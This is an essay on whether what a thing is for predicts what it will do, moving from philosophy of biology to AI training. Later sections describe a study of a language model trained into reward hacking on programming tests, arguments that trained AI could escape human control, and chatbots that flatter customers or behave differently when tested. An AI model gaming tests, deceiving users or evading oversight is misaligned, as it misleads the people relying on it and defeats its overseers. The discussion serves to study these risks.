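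Millikan's argument against laws of function is stronger. Things with the same function may work on different principles and need different conditions, so there is no informative law that they will all perform it, other things being equal. Brain cells doing long division need oxygen, while computer chips need electric current. A bat can catch a silent mosquito in the dark, but a human can't. A law covering every such case would be empty. It could state only that each thing would perform its function in some circumstances or other, and with enough outside help we can get almost anything to produce almost any effect. Millikan does allow that there might be separate laws for human reasons, dolphin reasons and Martian reasons. We could use those to make predictions, but only if we knew what kind of creature we were dealing with as well as what its reasons were for.

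Functional claims can still explain what happens. Suppose a washing machine stops filling too early because somebody put the soap straight into the tub, and the rising suds tripped the switch that cuts off the water. To understand this, we need to know that the switch is for stopping the water when the tub is full. We can explain the failure afterward even if nobody could have predicted it.

Millikan's use of "accidentally" in her conclusion leaves room for functions that support forecasts, and she says that blood circulation and blinking are pretty regular. But she holds that regularity isn't what makes something a function, and that a science of functions need not find it. This is consistent with her confidence about the smoke alarm, because how often alarms work is a separate fact from what they are for.

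In one respect, Millikan may have underestimated how much a purpose can predict. She notes that the body has several ways of cooling itself, including sweating, widening the small blood vessels, becoming lethargic and looking for a cooler place. She takes this duplication as a sign that each method is likely to fail, but it also makes cooling more reliable. Suppose there are five methods, each sufficient on its own on 60 per cent of hot days, and that they fail independently. All five will fail on 0.4⁵ of hot days, or about 1 per cent. An observer who knows only that the methods are for keeping cool would predict very well whether the body stays cool, but would do badly at predicting which method cools it. The failures are not independent in a real body, where serious heatstroke can disable several methods at once, so the true figure would be higher.

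Philosophers once treated this pattern as a mark of goal-directed systems. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes Ernest Nagel's account, on which such a system can reach its goal by different routes and adjusts internally when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. We can predict that figure for a healthy person without knowing whether she will drink more this afternoon or sweat less.

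### Fodor on motives

People who forecast from a purpose sometimes treat it as a motive. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to this in *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism* (1998), a review of books by the psychologists Steven Pinker and Henry Plotkin. In his example, Jones is carrying an umbrella. That would be reasonable if it were raining and he wanted to keep dry, and equally reasonable if he were returning the umbrella to its owner. So the fact that a motive would make someone's behaviour rational is poor evidence that he has it. Fodor thought that writers on the evolution of the mind constantly ignored this. Looking after one's children would make sense for a person who wanted to spread his genes, but also for a person who simply cared about his children.

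The difference matters for prediction. Until Jones reaches the owner's house, the two motives lead to the same behaviour. After that, if his motive was to return the umbrella, we can expect him to walk home in the rain without one. Similarly, a parent who wanted only to spread her genes ought to lose interest in her child on learning that the hospital had given her the wrong baby, but few parents would.

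Okasha gives a case in which function and goal differ and conscious motive is not at issue. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day. Larry Wright pointed out in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as an experimenter can show with a lamp. He thought the function of the behaviour was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the function is more likely something else that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. In either case, an observer who treated the function as the animal's goal would wrongly predict how the plankton respond to the lamp.

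Fodor thought that behaviour almost always has more than one possible motive. That seems too pessimistic if we can watch someone in more than one situation. If Jones carries the umbrella only on wet days, and takes it home afterwards, he is probably not returning it. Fodor's complaint also doesn't apply to many predictions from purpose. When Parker calculated how long a male dung fly should mate, he didn't assume that the fly wanted anything. Pinker expressly denies in his book that people strive to spread their genes. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, his reply to a later book by Fodor, Pinker rejects the claim that evolution adds nothing to our understanding of the mind.

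### Sober's classroom

According to Step 1, a functional claim explains why a kind of thing exists. Philosophers disagree about whether it also explains why a particular member of the kind has the traits it does. Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that it does not. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everybody in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. That child can read because of her parents, her teachers and her own efforts, and could have done so even if the school had turned her away. Sober thought that natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of sharp-eyed hawks, but that each hawk has sharp eyes because of the genes it inherited and the way it developed.

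Karen Neander replied in 1988 that Sober had overlooked what happens when selection acts repeatedly. Suppose a better eye requires two mutations, A and B, a million hawks hatch in each generation, and B arises in one hatchling in a million. If one hawk in a thousand carries A, a hawk with both mutations will appear about once in a thousand generations. If selection has already spread A to every hawk, such a hawk will appear about once a generation. So selection can help to explain why any hawks have both mutations, in addition to making the combination common once it exists.

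Sober continued to hold that this doesn't explain why one particular hawk has good eyes. Part of the difficulty is saying what would have happened to that hawk without the earlier selection. Different birds would have mated and produced different chicks. If a hawk could not have had any parents but its own, this hawk would probably never have existed, and it is hard to see how selection could then explain why it has good eyes instead of poor ones. But Neander can fairly say that selection is part of the history that led to this hawk's genes, and that an account of its eyes that ignored this history would be incomplete.

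A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the admission rule is excellent evidence that Marisa can read even if Sober is right that it does nothing to explain why she can. A visitor who knows the rule and sees her sitting in the classroom can confidently predict that she will be able to read the notice on the door.

The classroom allows better prediction than natural selection does, because the school tested Marisa herself, whereas selection acted on the hawk's ancestors. A closer comparison would be a classroom of children whose grandparents had passed the test. The visitor would then need to know how reliably the ability to read runs in families. In biology, the claim that selection produced a trait already implies that offspring tended to resemble their parents in that trait, at least in the past. E. O. Wilson, for example, suggested in 1975 that humans evolved to be xenophobic.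 Sober, in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, points out that for this to be true, our ancestors must have varied in how xenophobic they were, the more xenophobic ones must have been fitter, and their offspring must have tended to inherit the trait. Mutations or changed surroundings may have weakened the resemblance since then, which is one reason why the history supports only a probability.

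### Whether the argument rules out probability

The first three steps of the different-science argument are sound, but they show only that a system's purpose doesn't entail what it will do, which the silent alarm already showed. Step 4 is right that Marisa's behaviour depends on her present abilities, but we can have good evidence about those abilities without examining them. The admission rule is such evidence. Millikan similarly says that having a function is "causally impotent". She is right that having the function of pumping doesn't make a heart pump. But forecasters need evidence, and evidence doesn't have to cause what it supports. Since purposes could be evidence about behaviour without causing it, it would take a further argument to show that they don't help us predict it.

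Rarely performed functions are also less of an obstacle to prediction than they seem. Millikan mentions a rumour that human babies go into instant hibernation when they fall into very cold water. Suppose this is true, and that the ability has saved one baby in every 10,000. Selection could spread such an ability in a large enough population, and it would then have a function that 9,999 babies in 10,000 never perform, because nearly all babies stay out of icy water. If a baby has just fallen through the ice, we can't infer from the rarity of such accidents whether the ability will work.

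A deer's alarm state is for protecting it from danger, but deer also startle at many harmless noises, so we can't safely infer from a startled deer that a wolf is nearby. That doesn't rule out predicting what the deer will do when it sees a wolf.

Sperm are a counterexample, because most of them fail even in the situation where they are supposed to succeed. A sperm cell's purpose is a very poor guide to whether it will fertilise an egg, since that depends on competition with millions of other sperm and on whether there is an egg to reach. Its purpose is a much better guide to whether it can swim, which depends mostly on the cell itself.

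A healthy person's heart, by contrast, will almost certainly go on pumping for the next minute, although it has a function in exactly the same sense as a sperm cell does. As with the alarms in the two towns, we can't tell from the purpose alone how likely success is. The different-science view is right that anyone who reasons "it is for E, so it will probably do E" is relying on something more, usually a belief about how often things of that kind succeed.

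This view goes too far if it concludes that purpose contributes nothing to prediction. Correlation alone works only where somebody has already made the relevant observations. A biologist who relied only on past counts would have had to count the broods of second *Nasonia* mothers before she could draw the curve Werren predicted for them.

### Whether the two sciences can stay apart

Step 5 also assumes that biology and psychology divide neatly into a science of history and a science of individuals. Laland and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, think that Mayr's distinction has done some good, but that it has also helped to protect the dominant view of evolution from change and may now hamper progress. They connect it with several current disputes, including those over development, cooperation, the evolution of language and niche construction. In niche construction,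 organisms alter their surroundings and so alter the selection that acts on them. For example, people who kept animals for milk created conditions that favoured adults who could digest it. To explain why that ability spread, we need to know what those farmers did as well as what selection favoured.

This is a good reason not to treat proximate and ultimate causes as separate subjects. It shows that facts about individuals help explain selection, but a forecaster needs to reason in the other direction, from what selection favoured to what an individual will do.

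Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) offer a more direct challenge in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* They argue that a psychology without evolution is possible in principle but would be "strange and unattractive". Nearly all psychologists suppose that mental mechanisms do something useful for the whole person; for example, that vision is for recognising things and moving around. According to Nettle and Scott-Phillips, talk of functional design presupposes a history of natural selection, whether or not the psychologist mentions it. One of their examples is research showing that infants assume a physical object will hold together and that nothing can act on it from a distance. Psychologists who study such assumptions rely heavily on ideas about how the assumptions might be useful, although many of these psychologists would not call themselves evolutionary psychologists.

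Those who do call themselves evolutionary psychologists are mostly trying to find out how the mind works, which is the first of Tinbergen's questions. Nettle and Scott-Phillips say the school started by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby uses function to predict features of a mechanism that nobody has yet observed. For example, biologists had worked out when unrelated individuals can gain by exchanging favours. Cosmides and Tooby reasoned that people who do this successfully would need ways of remembering their partners and detecting cheats, so they looked for mechanisms specialised for those tasks. That such mechanisms exist was only a starting assumption, which they could revise if it proved unproductive, because natural selection need not have divided up the mind as biologists divide up their theories.

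Millikan's own account of behaviour makes it even harder to keep function out of a predictive science. A film of a bird records only its movements. Anyone who calls some of them courtship and others nest-building is already saying what they are for. An ethologist may predict entirely from hormones and day length that a bird will start courting this week, but she needs a functional term to say what she is predicting.

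Knowing a system's function still does not replace knowing its mechanism. Nettle and Scott-Phillips point out that psychologists who share all the assumptions of Cosmides and Tooby disagree about why people do better on a reasoning problem when it is presented in one way than in another. They also describe a popular explanation of obesity, on which sugar and fat were so scarce in the past that humans never evolved any limit on their appetite for them. This explanation predicts that the people who can afford the most food will be the fattest. In Western countries, however, obesity mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, and researchers have known for decades that people have mechanisms that regulate how much sugar they eat. Nettle and Scott-Phillips prefer an account on which appetite and metabolism respond to how reliable the food supply is. Both accounts treat appetite as an adaptation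 for getting enough to eat, but the first predicts that a rich person with plenty of food will overeat, and the second predicts that they will not.

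## The view that individuals carry out mechanisms, not purposes

Those who assign purpose to a different science think we can't use it to predict what an individual will do. Other writers go further and say that purpose can mislead us. They hold that an individual does whatever its mechanism does in a given situation. Often this is what the mechanism is for, but when it isn't, anyone who predicts from the purpose will confidently expect the wrong thing.

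Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, give an example from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection favoured people who avoided mating with their relatives. The mechanism that evolved seems to dampen sexual interest in anyone with whom a person lived closely during the first few years of life. Living together at that age was a reliable sign of kinship among our hunter-gatherer ancestors.

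The kibbutz children showed little interest in one another, as a forecaster who knew how this mechanism works would have expected. Someone who knew only that it is for avoiding incest would have expected them to find one another as attractive as any other unrelated people.

The kibbutz children's mechanism was working properly, unlike a smoke alarm with a flat battery. It responded to its usual signal in a place where the signal no longer indicated kinship. People without the mechanism would have behaved more as the first forecaster expected. So when conditions aren't normal, a system with a purpose can be less likely to do what serves that purpose than a system without one.

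### Counting children

Tooby and Cosmides argued against an approach common in the 1980s among anthropologists and behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings. On this approach, evolutionary theory predicts that people will maximise their inclusive fitness in their present circumstances. Inclusive fitness is roughly how much someone contributes to the genes of later generations, by having children and by helping relatives have them. Tooby and Cosmides admit that few researchers took either side consistently.

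Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species comes from a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied that no mind could run on such a rule, just as no chess program could consist only of the rule "win". A chess player needs some way to choose a move before the result of the game is known. People likewise need some way to choose what to eat and whom to marry before they know how many children they will raise to maturity.

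The two sides also disagreed about what would count as a test. Crook and Crook had studied Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman marries several men, and concluded from the numbers of children that it raised reproductive success in certain conditions. They took this to be a test of Darwinism, because they thought its central prediction was that people try "consciously or unconsciously" to optimise their reproductive success. Symons doubted that it tested anything about the mind. If the numbers had come out differently, he said, the Crooks would probably not have concluded that people lack a disposition to learn adaptively.

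Symons wanted researchers to describe a mechanism precisely enough to say what information it responds to, and then look for evidence of that design. He thought the number of children people have is often poor evidence of design. People who run the highest fevers may have fewer children than people who never run one, because they were sicker to begin with, but fever is still for fighting infection.

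He also discusses the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew people who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk home the same day to get enough for the next 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. Symons saw no reason to expect a hidden advantage in smoking, because human brains evolved without these drugs. Anyone who expects people to maximise their fitness has to look for one.

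The biologist Richard Alexander defended the other side in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990). He argued that selection acts directly on behaviour, and on mechanisms only through their effects on behaviour, so researchers have to start with behaviour and ask what it achieves. He did not suppose that people consciously want to spread their genes. They might seek status, which may lead to power, then wealth, then the means to raise children. He also thought that the environment that shaped the human mind consisted mainly of other people, and so had changed less since the Stone Age than his opponents assumed.

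Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, add a reason for counting children that Symons's arguments don't remove. Nobody can know that a modern behaviour reduces fitness without measuring fitness. Listing differences between modern and ancestral life is not enough, because a mechanism can respond to something new without harming the person's reproduction. They also endorse the anthropologist Paul Turke's argument that comparing places where people do and don't behave adaptively can reveal which signals their mechanisms respond to.

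The small families of rich countries are the obvious place to make such measurements. Symons pointed out that most people there have far fewer children than they could, and know it, because some couples no richer than themselves have very large families. But a small family could still maximise fitness if each child did so much better that the parents ended up with more descendants. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have argued this. Goodman and colleagues tested the prediction with Swedish records covering several generations. As Stulp, Sear and Barrett report, people who limited their families had fewer descendants in the long run, although the descendants of large families had lower social status and less education.

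So the prediction from purpose failed, and Alexander's own account suggests why. Status, power and wealth are proxies for reproduction, and people can keep pursuing them after these stop leading to children. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (2016) mentions the idea that a psychology that once tied status to fitness helped to drive birth rates down. A forecaster who took Alexander's advice would therefore predict that people will seek status, but not how many grandchildren they will have, and Tooby and Cosmides could accept that forecast.

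By 2016, according to Stulp, Sear and Barrett, most behavioural ecologists agreed that organisms have no general mechanism for maximising fitness. The remaining dispute was over how often modern behaviour still serves fitness. Behavioural ecologists start by assuming that people are flexible enough to find good solutions, and they treat each failure as something to discover. *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality* (2026) describes an experiment in this tradition that varied people's income and the economic inequality between the sexes. But an inherited mechanism that takes income, or something like it, as a signal would also make preferences shift with income. Flexibility alone can't settle the question, because the two sides make different predictions only where the flexible response would lower fitness.

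### Toasters and taste buds

The slogan for this view comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a mechanism that selection built, and an individual executes it by running it. Selection acted on a person's ancestors, and she inherited the resulting mechanisms, but it can't adjust her behaviour to suit her own needs. On this view, to explain why she salts her eggs, we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of getting it in the Stone Age, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

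Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave the slogan its better-known form, "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". In *Evolutionary Psychology* (2007), he compares an organism to a toaster. Nobody expects a toaster to change shape when someone tries to push in a whole loaf, because the intention to make toast is a fact about the designer. Yudkowsky thinks we do make this kind of mistake about people, because they have purposes of their own and we confuse these with the evolutionary purposes of their organs. He describes a man and a woman who meet in a bar, are drawn to signs that once indicated fertility and status, and go to a hotel with a condom. Their attraction works just as it did 50,000 years ago, when it reliably led to children.

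Most people know from experience that eating too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals does not make lettuce taste delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Yudkowsky and Grognor argue in *Adaptation Executors* that it would if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness.

Unlike a toaster, many mechanisms adjust to what the body needs. A rat short of salt will drink salty water it would normally refuse. We could predict from the purpose of appetite that the rat would seek what it lacks, without studying its brain. But humans have no comparable craving for most vitamins. Whether a prediction from purpose succeeds therefore depends on which needs the mechanism responds to, and we can't learn that from the slogan.

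### Beetles and beer bottles

In 1983 two entomologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, described large brown beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with beer bottles. The bottles were short, of shiny brown glass, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. To check that the bottles attracted the males, Gwynne and Rentz put four of them on open ground. Within half an hour, beetles had found two of the bottles. Males on a bottle did not leave until somebody removed them, and one stayed while ants bit him.

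Male beetles respond to a large, shiny, brown, dimpled surface, and a bottle fits that description better than any female beetle. Selection favoured this response because it led to fertilised eggs, but someone who predicted from that purpose would have wrongly expected a male to give up on a bottle, since it never laid any.

Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman gave a general account of such cases in 2002. An animal can't observe how many offspring a choice will bring, so it relies on cues that went along with good results in the past. When people suddenly change its surroundings, a cue can stop being a sign of good results, and the animal then makes a choice that used to be right but is now bad. Schlaepfer and his colleagues called this an evolutionary trap. *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023) mentions seabirds that choose floating plastic over fish, and insects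 that lay their eggs on asphalt instead of on a pond's surface.

These cases show that behaviour can depart completely from its purpose even in a healthy animal. They don't show how often this happens, because biologists notice when a beetle courts a bottle but have no reason to report the usual courtship between beetles. The cases also make forecasting from mechanism look more successful than it was. As far as anyone knows, nobody predicted that the beetles would court bottles before it was observed. Knowing the mechanism helped afterwards, when it led Gwynne and Rentz to expect that bottles on open ground would attract more males. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* (2019) warns against assuming that every modern behaviour is a trap of this kind, since a flexible mechanism that is serving its purpose would also produce some variety.

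### What a reward does to a network

AI researchers have a similar dispute about whether a system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. The view that it does resembles some anthropologists' view that people strive for fitness. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people who think such a system wants reward misunderstand what reward does during training.

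Suppose that a chatbot can begin its answer in either a confident or a hesitant tone, and that one adjustable number, z, determines how likely each is. The probability of a confident tone is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

so when z is 0 the two are equally likely. One of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning changes every adjustable number θ in the network after each answer by

Δθ = α × R × ∂(log π)/∂θ

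Here R is the reward, π is the probability that the network gave to the answer it produced, and α sets the size of the step. The last term measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the logarithm of that probability. For a confident answer, this term equals 1 − p, so z rises by α × R × (1 − p).

If α and R are both 1, one rewarded confident answer raises z from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of confidence from 50 to 62 per cent. A second raises the probability to 71 per cent. Real training steps are much smaller and change billions of numbers at once. Developers usually subtract an average score from R, so answers scoring below average become less likely.

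The reward R appears only in the rule that changes z. When the chatbot next answers a customer, its program calculates p from z without using R. If the developers turn off the rewards, the chatbot is still confident 71 per cent of the time. It can behave in ways that used to earn a reward without wanting one, or even containing any representation of one.

Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about the rubbish and the bin at the time, so each press strengthens the connections that recognise rubbish and guide the arm. Together, these may lead the robot to tidy up without leading it to seek button presses. Turner therefore argues that we can't infer that a system will pursue reward just because developers trained it with reward. He doesn't rule it out, though. If a network already represented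 reward and acted to get it, success would strengthen that tendency too, and some recent models do seem to behave this way.

This is a strong argument against forecasting from the formal objective. It does not rule out forecasting from the reinforced behaviour, which Turner focuses on. But the update strengthens whatever produced the rewarded answer, and the answer alone may not show what that was.

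Turner, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz report an example in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave a language model instructions that encouraged it to cheat on programming tasks by satisfying the tests without solving the problem. They then discarded every answer that cheated, removed the instructions, and trained the model on the rest. The retrained model cheated more than it had before. The remaining answers were honest, but the reasoning written out in them contained more about cheating than usual, and training strengthened that as well. Someone who knew only which final answers the training favoured would have predicted less cheating.

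### Whether developers get what they train for

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the lesson of evolution to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Selection favoured ancestors who sought out sugar because it gave them energy. But people inherited a liking for sweetness itself, and once they knew enough chemistry they made sucralose, which is very sweet and provides almost no energy. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, training will favour any drive that leads to good behaviour during training, and many different drives would. A far more capable system would have options that never came up in training, and it would take the ones that best satisfied its drives. They think it very unlikely that those options would be good for us, and conclude that building such a system would lead to human extinction.

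The chapter's title describes what developers intend better than it describes the behaviour they reinforce. For example, the firm whose raters liked a confident tone reinforced that tone, whether or not it intended to.

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents the disagreement as a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia objects that developers routinely train systems for very specific tasks, and that this works extremely well. In her favourite example, researchers trained a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. They looked inside the network and found that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition.

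Doomimir also has examples that support his view. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia answers that this should surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about the selection. The breeders wanted productive hens, but they were selecting for hens that laid more than the others in the coop, and the simplest way for a hen to do that was to bully the others. She is right that the behaviour makes sense once we describe the selection correctly, but it is much harder to find the correct description before seeing the behaviour.

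Her main reply is that developers can supply as much guidance as they like. Natural selection, as she describes it, recorded only which genes became more common. A developer can check a network against billions of examples of what it should do, which leaves far fewer ways for it to go wrong. She adds that reinforcement learning often limits how far a model can move from the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Developers do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, in proportion to

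log(p/q)

where q is the probability that the original model would have given an answer and p is the probability that the retrained model gives it. If the retrained model always gives an answer that the original gave half the time, this comes to about 0.7. If the original gave it once in a million times, it comes to about 13.8. A strange trick for winning reward would therefore have to earn a great deal to be worth the penalty.

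This was a good reason for confidence in the chatbots of a few years ago, but it applies less well to some later reasoning models. The French company Mistral, for example, removed the penalty when it trained its Magistral model in 2025. Simplicia also assumes that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and needs only a little reinforcement learning to steer it, but developers have since relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily.

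### How far training resembles evolution

Several replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument deny that humans are an example of training gone wrong. One concerns what evolution "trained" us for. Simplicia points out that we could describe a farmer who breeds cows for milk as breeding them for fitness, since the cows he breeds from are by definition the fitter ones. We don't, because he selects for milk, and fitness only measures how strongly he selects for it.

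The same is true when nobody is doing the selecting. Dark moths left more offspring than pale ones when soot blackened the trees of industrial England, and pale moths did better again once the air was clean. The moths never acquired fitness as an additional trait. On this description, human evolution favoured people who ate, mated, made friends and cared for their children. People still do these things, so their behaviour roughly matches what was selected for.

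A fair reply is that dark moths spread in sooty woods and pale ones in clean woods because birds found them harder to see there, which an account that mentions only colours leaves out. This reply matters for predicting behaviour. Simplicia says that aliens who watched our ancestors could have foreseen that civilised people would care about sex and sugar rather than the frequency of their genes. That seems right, and the aliens would have based their forecast on the particular behaviours that selection favoured. It is less clear that they would have foreseen condoms or sucralose, because they would have needed to know that the mechanisms respond to pleasure and sweetness.

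By contrast, Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape, if success is measured by something like the number of copies of a species' genes. He adds that if intelligence tended to break the link between behaviour and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that lost interest in reproducing, and we don't. He thinks critics who point to condoms are focusing on one detail of a design that has done extremely well by this measure.

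The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its number of copies, and that the share can rise while the number falls. Suppose that each offspring has one parent, a share p of the population carries gene A, and individuals without A leave 1.1 − 0.2p offspring each. Carriers always leave 2 per cent more than that, so A spreads. While A is rare, the population grows by about 10 per cent in each generation. Once everyone has A, each individual leaves (1.1 − 0.2) × 1.02, or about 0.92 offspring, and the population shrinks towards extinction. Cannell replied that selection among larger groups works against such genes, but TekhneMakre thinks this kind of selection is much weaker.

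Human numbers are impressive on any measure, but they are evidence from only one species over a short period. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* (2024) notes that birth rates fell below the level that keeps a population steady within one or two generations as societies shifted to smaller families. More importantly, Cannell allows that the mechanisms he admires will fail in many individuals, perhaps most, and says this is irrelevant at the level of the species. But it matters for predicting whether a particular couple will have children. Tooby and Cosmides would still be right about individuals even if his argument were entirely correct.

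In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the comparison between evolution and AI training fails because the two act on different things. Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain with certain innate rewards and a capacity to learn, and each brain then learns most of what it knows from its own life. Training directly adjusts the network that produces the behavior. People today learn in the modern environment rather than the ancestral one, and they love ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. The corresponding AI system would be one whose developers rewarded it for eating ice cream, and it would be no surprise if that system came to love ice cream too.

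This weakens the analogy considerably but doesn't dispose of it. The taste for sweetness still evolved before ice cream existed, when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey. Pope's argument is most reassuring about situations that developers can include in training. In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill made the related point that natural selection wasn't aimed at producing creatures that would go on maximising fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers do try to get good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

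Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about a situation that developers can't safely rehearse, in which a system really could escape human control. We have to predict what it would do there from its behaviour in other situations, and experiments on goal misgeneralisation have shown that a system can behave perfectly in training and then competently pursue something else. When Simplicia says that current methods seem to be working, Doomimir answers that of course they do, because developers have optimised the models to seem good to them. A chatbot that learned to give true answers and one that learned to give answers its raters wouldn't mark as wrong will say the same things as long as the raters check carefully, so a customer can't tell from those answers which of the two she is about to consult.

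## The view that purpose is evidence about mechanism

The customer can't tell which chatbot she is consulting, but she can estimate how likely each kind is and consider how each would answer her question. Those who treat purpose as evidence about mechanism think that every sound prediction from purpose works this way. They accept that an individual does whatever its mechanism does. But people usually have to predict what a thing will do without having examined its mechanism, and what it is for may be the best clue they have to how it works.

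Let F be the statement of what a thing is for, S the situation it now faces, and B the behaviour we want to predict. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the mechanisms it might have, described so that it has exactly one of them. Then

P(B | F, S) = Σᵢ P(Mᵢ | F) × P(B | Mᵢ, S)

Σ means we calculate the product for each possible mechanism and add the results. P(Mᵢ | F) is the probability that a system with this purpose has that mechanism. To estimate it, we need to know how selection, training or a designer tends to produce mechanisms. P(B | Mᵢ, S) is the probability that the mechanism would produce the behaviour in this situation, which is a question for people who study mechanisms.

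The equation assumes that once we know the mechanism and the situation, learning the purpose should not change our prediction. In Millikan's example of an accidental double of a living person, a cardiologist would make the same forecast for both hearts, although only the original's has a function. The assumption holds only if we describe the mechanism in enough detail. If all we know about an alarm is that a sensor sets off a siren, it still helps to learn that the alarm is for detecting smoke rather than carbon monoxide.

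The equation also depends on the assumption that the situation is not evidence about the mechanism. That assumption would be wrong for a warbler still in New Hampshire in January, because its presence there suggests a fault in whatever should have sent it south.

A forecaster could have reasoned in this way about the kibbutz children. Our ancestors couldn't observe directly who shared their genes, so any mechanism for avoiding incest had to rely on some sign of kinship. If the sign was growing up together, the children would feel little attraction to one another. If it was a similar smell, they would feel as much attraction as other unrelated people do. Someone who thought growing up together was the more likely sign would have made the right prediction without examining anyone's brain.

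### A chatbot with three possible mechanisms

Suppose a firm has trained a chatbot, intending it to answer customers truthfully. The chatbot may have acquired that goal, or a proxy for it, such as giving answers that people like. Or it may pursue reward, and choose whichever answer it expects to score highest. From what we know of the firm's training methods, we assign these three possibilities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

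A familiar question is one the raters could answer by checking the manual. In the new situation, a customer's heater has a dangerous fault that the manual doesn't mention, and she hopes to hear that it is harmless.

| Mechanism | Probability, given the purpose | Chance of a true answer to a familiar question | Chance of a true answer to the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
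| Proxy | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

For a familiar question, all three mechanisms give the same figure, so the prediction is 0.98. For the new question, it is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.595

The chatbot has the same purpose in both situations, but in the new one it matters which mechanism it has.

The firm cannot raise this figure by pointing to a long record of true answers to familiar questions. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the probability of each mechanism by the probability of what we observed if that mechanism were the real one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. A true answer to a familiar question has a probability of 0.98 under all three mechanisms, so observing one leaves their probabilities unchanged. After a thousand such answers, the prediction for the new question is still 0.595.

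In practice, the mechanisms would probably lead to true answers at slightly different rates even on familiar questions. If the proxy did so 97.9 per cent of the time instead of 98, a hundred true answers in a row would raise the prediction to about 0.61. But a single true answer to a question like the one about the heater would raise the prediction for the next such question to about 0.91, because a chatbot without the intended goal would have been unlikely to give it. This assumes that the chatbot doesn't answer differently when it recognises a test, though a chatbot that pursues reward might.

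More seriously, our list may leave out the mechanism the chatbot has. If we set aside a probability of 0.05 for mechanisms nobody has thought of, and reduce the others in proportion, the prediction becomes a range from about 0.57 to 0.62. For a new kind of AI system, 0.05 may be far too little.

### From the best behaviour to the best mechanism

Biologists who use optimality models, such as Parker's model of the dung fly, write as if an animal had whatever mechanism produces the best behaviour. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen called one assumption behind this practice the "phenotypic gambit". A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. According to Osinga and Marshall, the gambit treats traits as if they were "under simple genetic control at a single haploid locus". The modeller assumes that one gene determines the behaviour and that each individual carries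 one copy of it, so offspring behave as their parent did. The most successful behaviour then spreads through the population, and the modeller can ignore the genetics.

Real inheritance can prevent this. Where malaria is common, people do best with one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which protects them against severe malaria. Two copies cause a serious disease. When both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children will too, so selection can't give everybody the best combination. Rubin (2016) argues more generally in *The phenotypic gambit* that how genes produce traits can alter the course of evolution in ways a model without genes can't predict, even in the long run. According to *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology*, biologists can study the costs and benefits of a behaviour well without genetics, but in some cases the gambit has led to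 wrong predictions.

*Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* describes a test of the gambit in blue tits. Taken together, the correlations between the nestlings' observable traits were a good guide to the underlying genetic correlations. But the observed correlation between docility and aggression towards a human handler was −0.46, while the genetic correlation was −0.75. A biologist who relied on the observed figure would probably underestimate how much less aggressive the birds would become if selection favoured docile ones.

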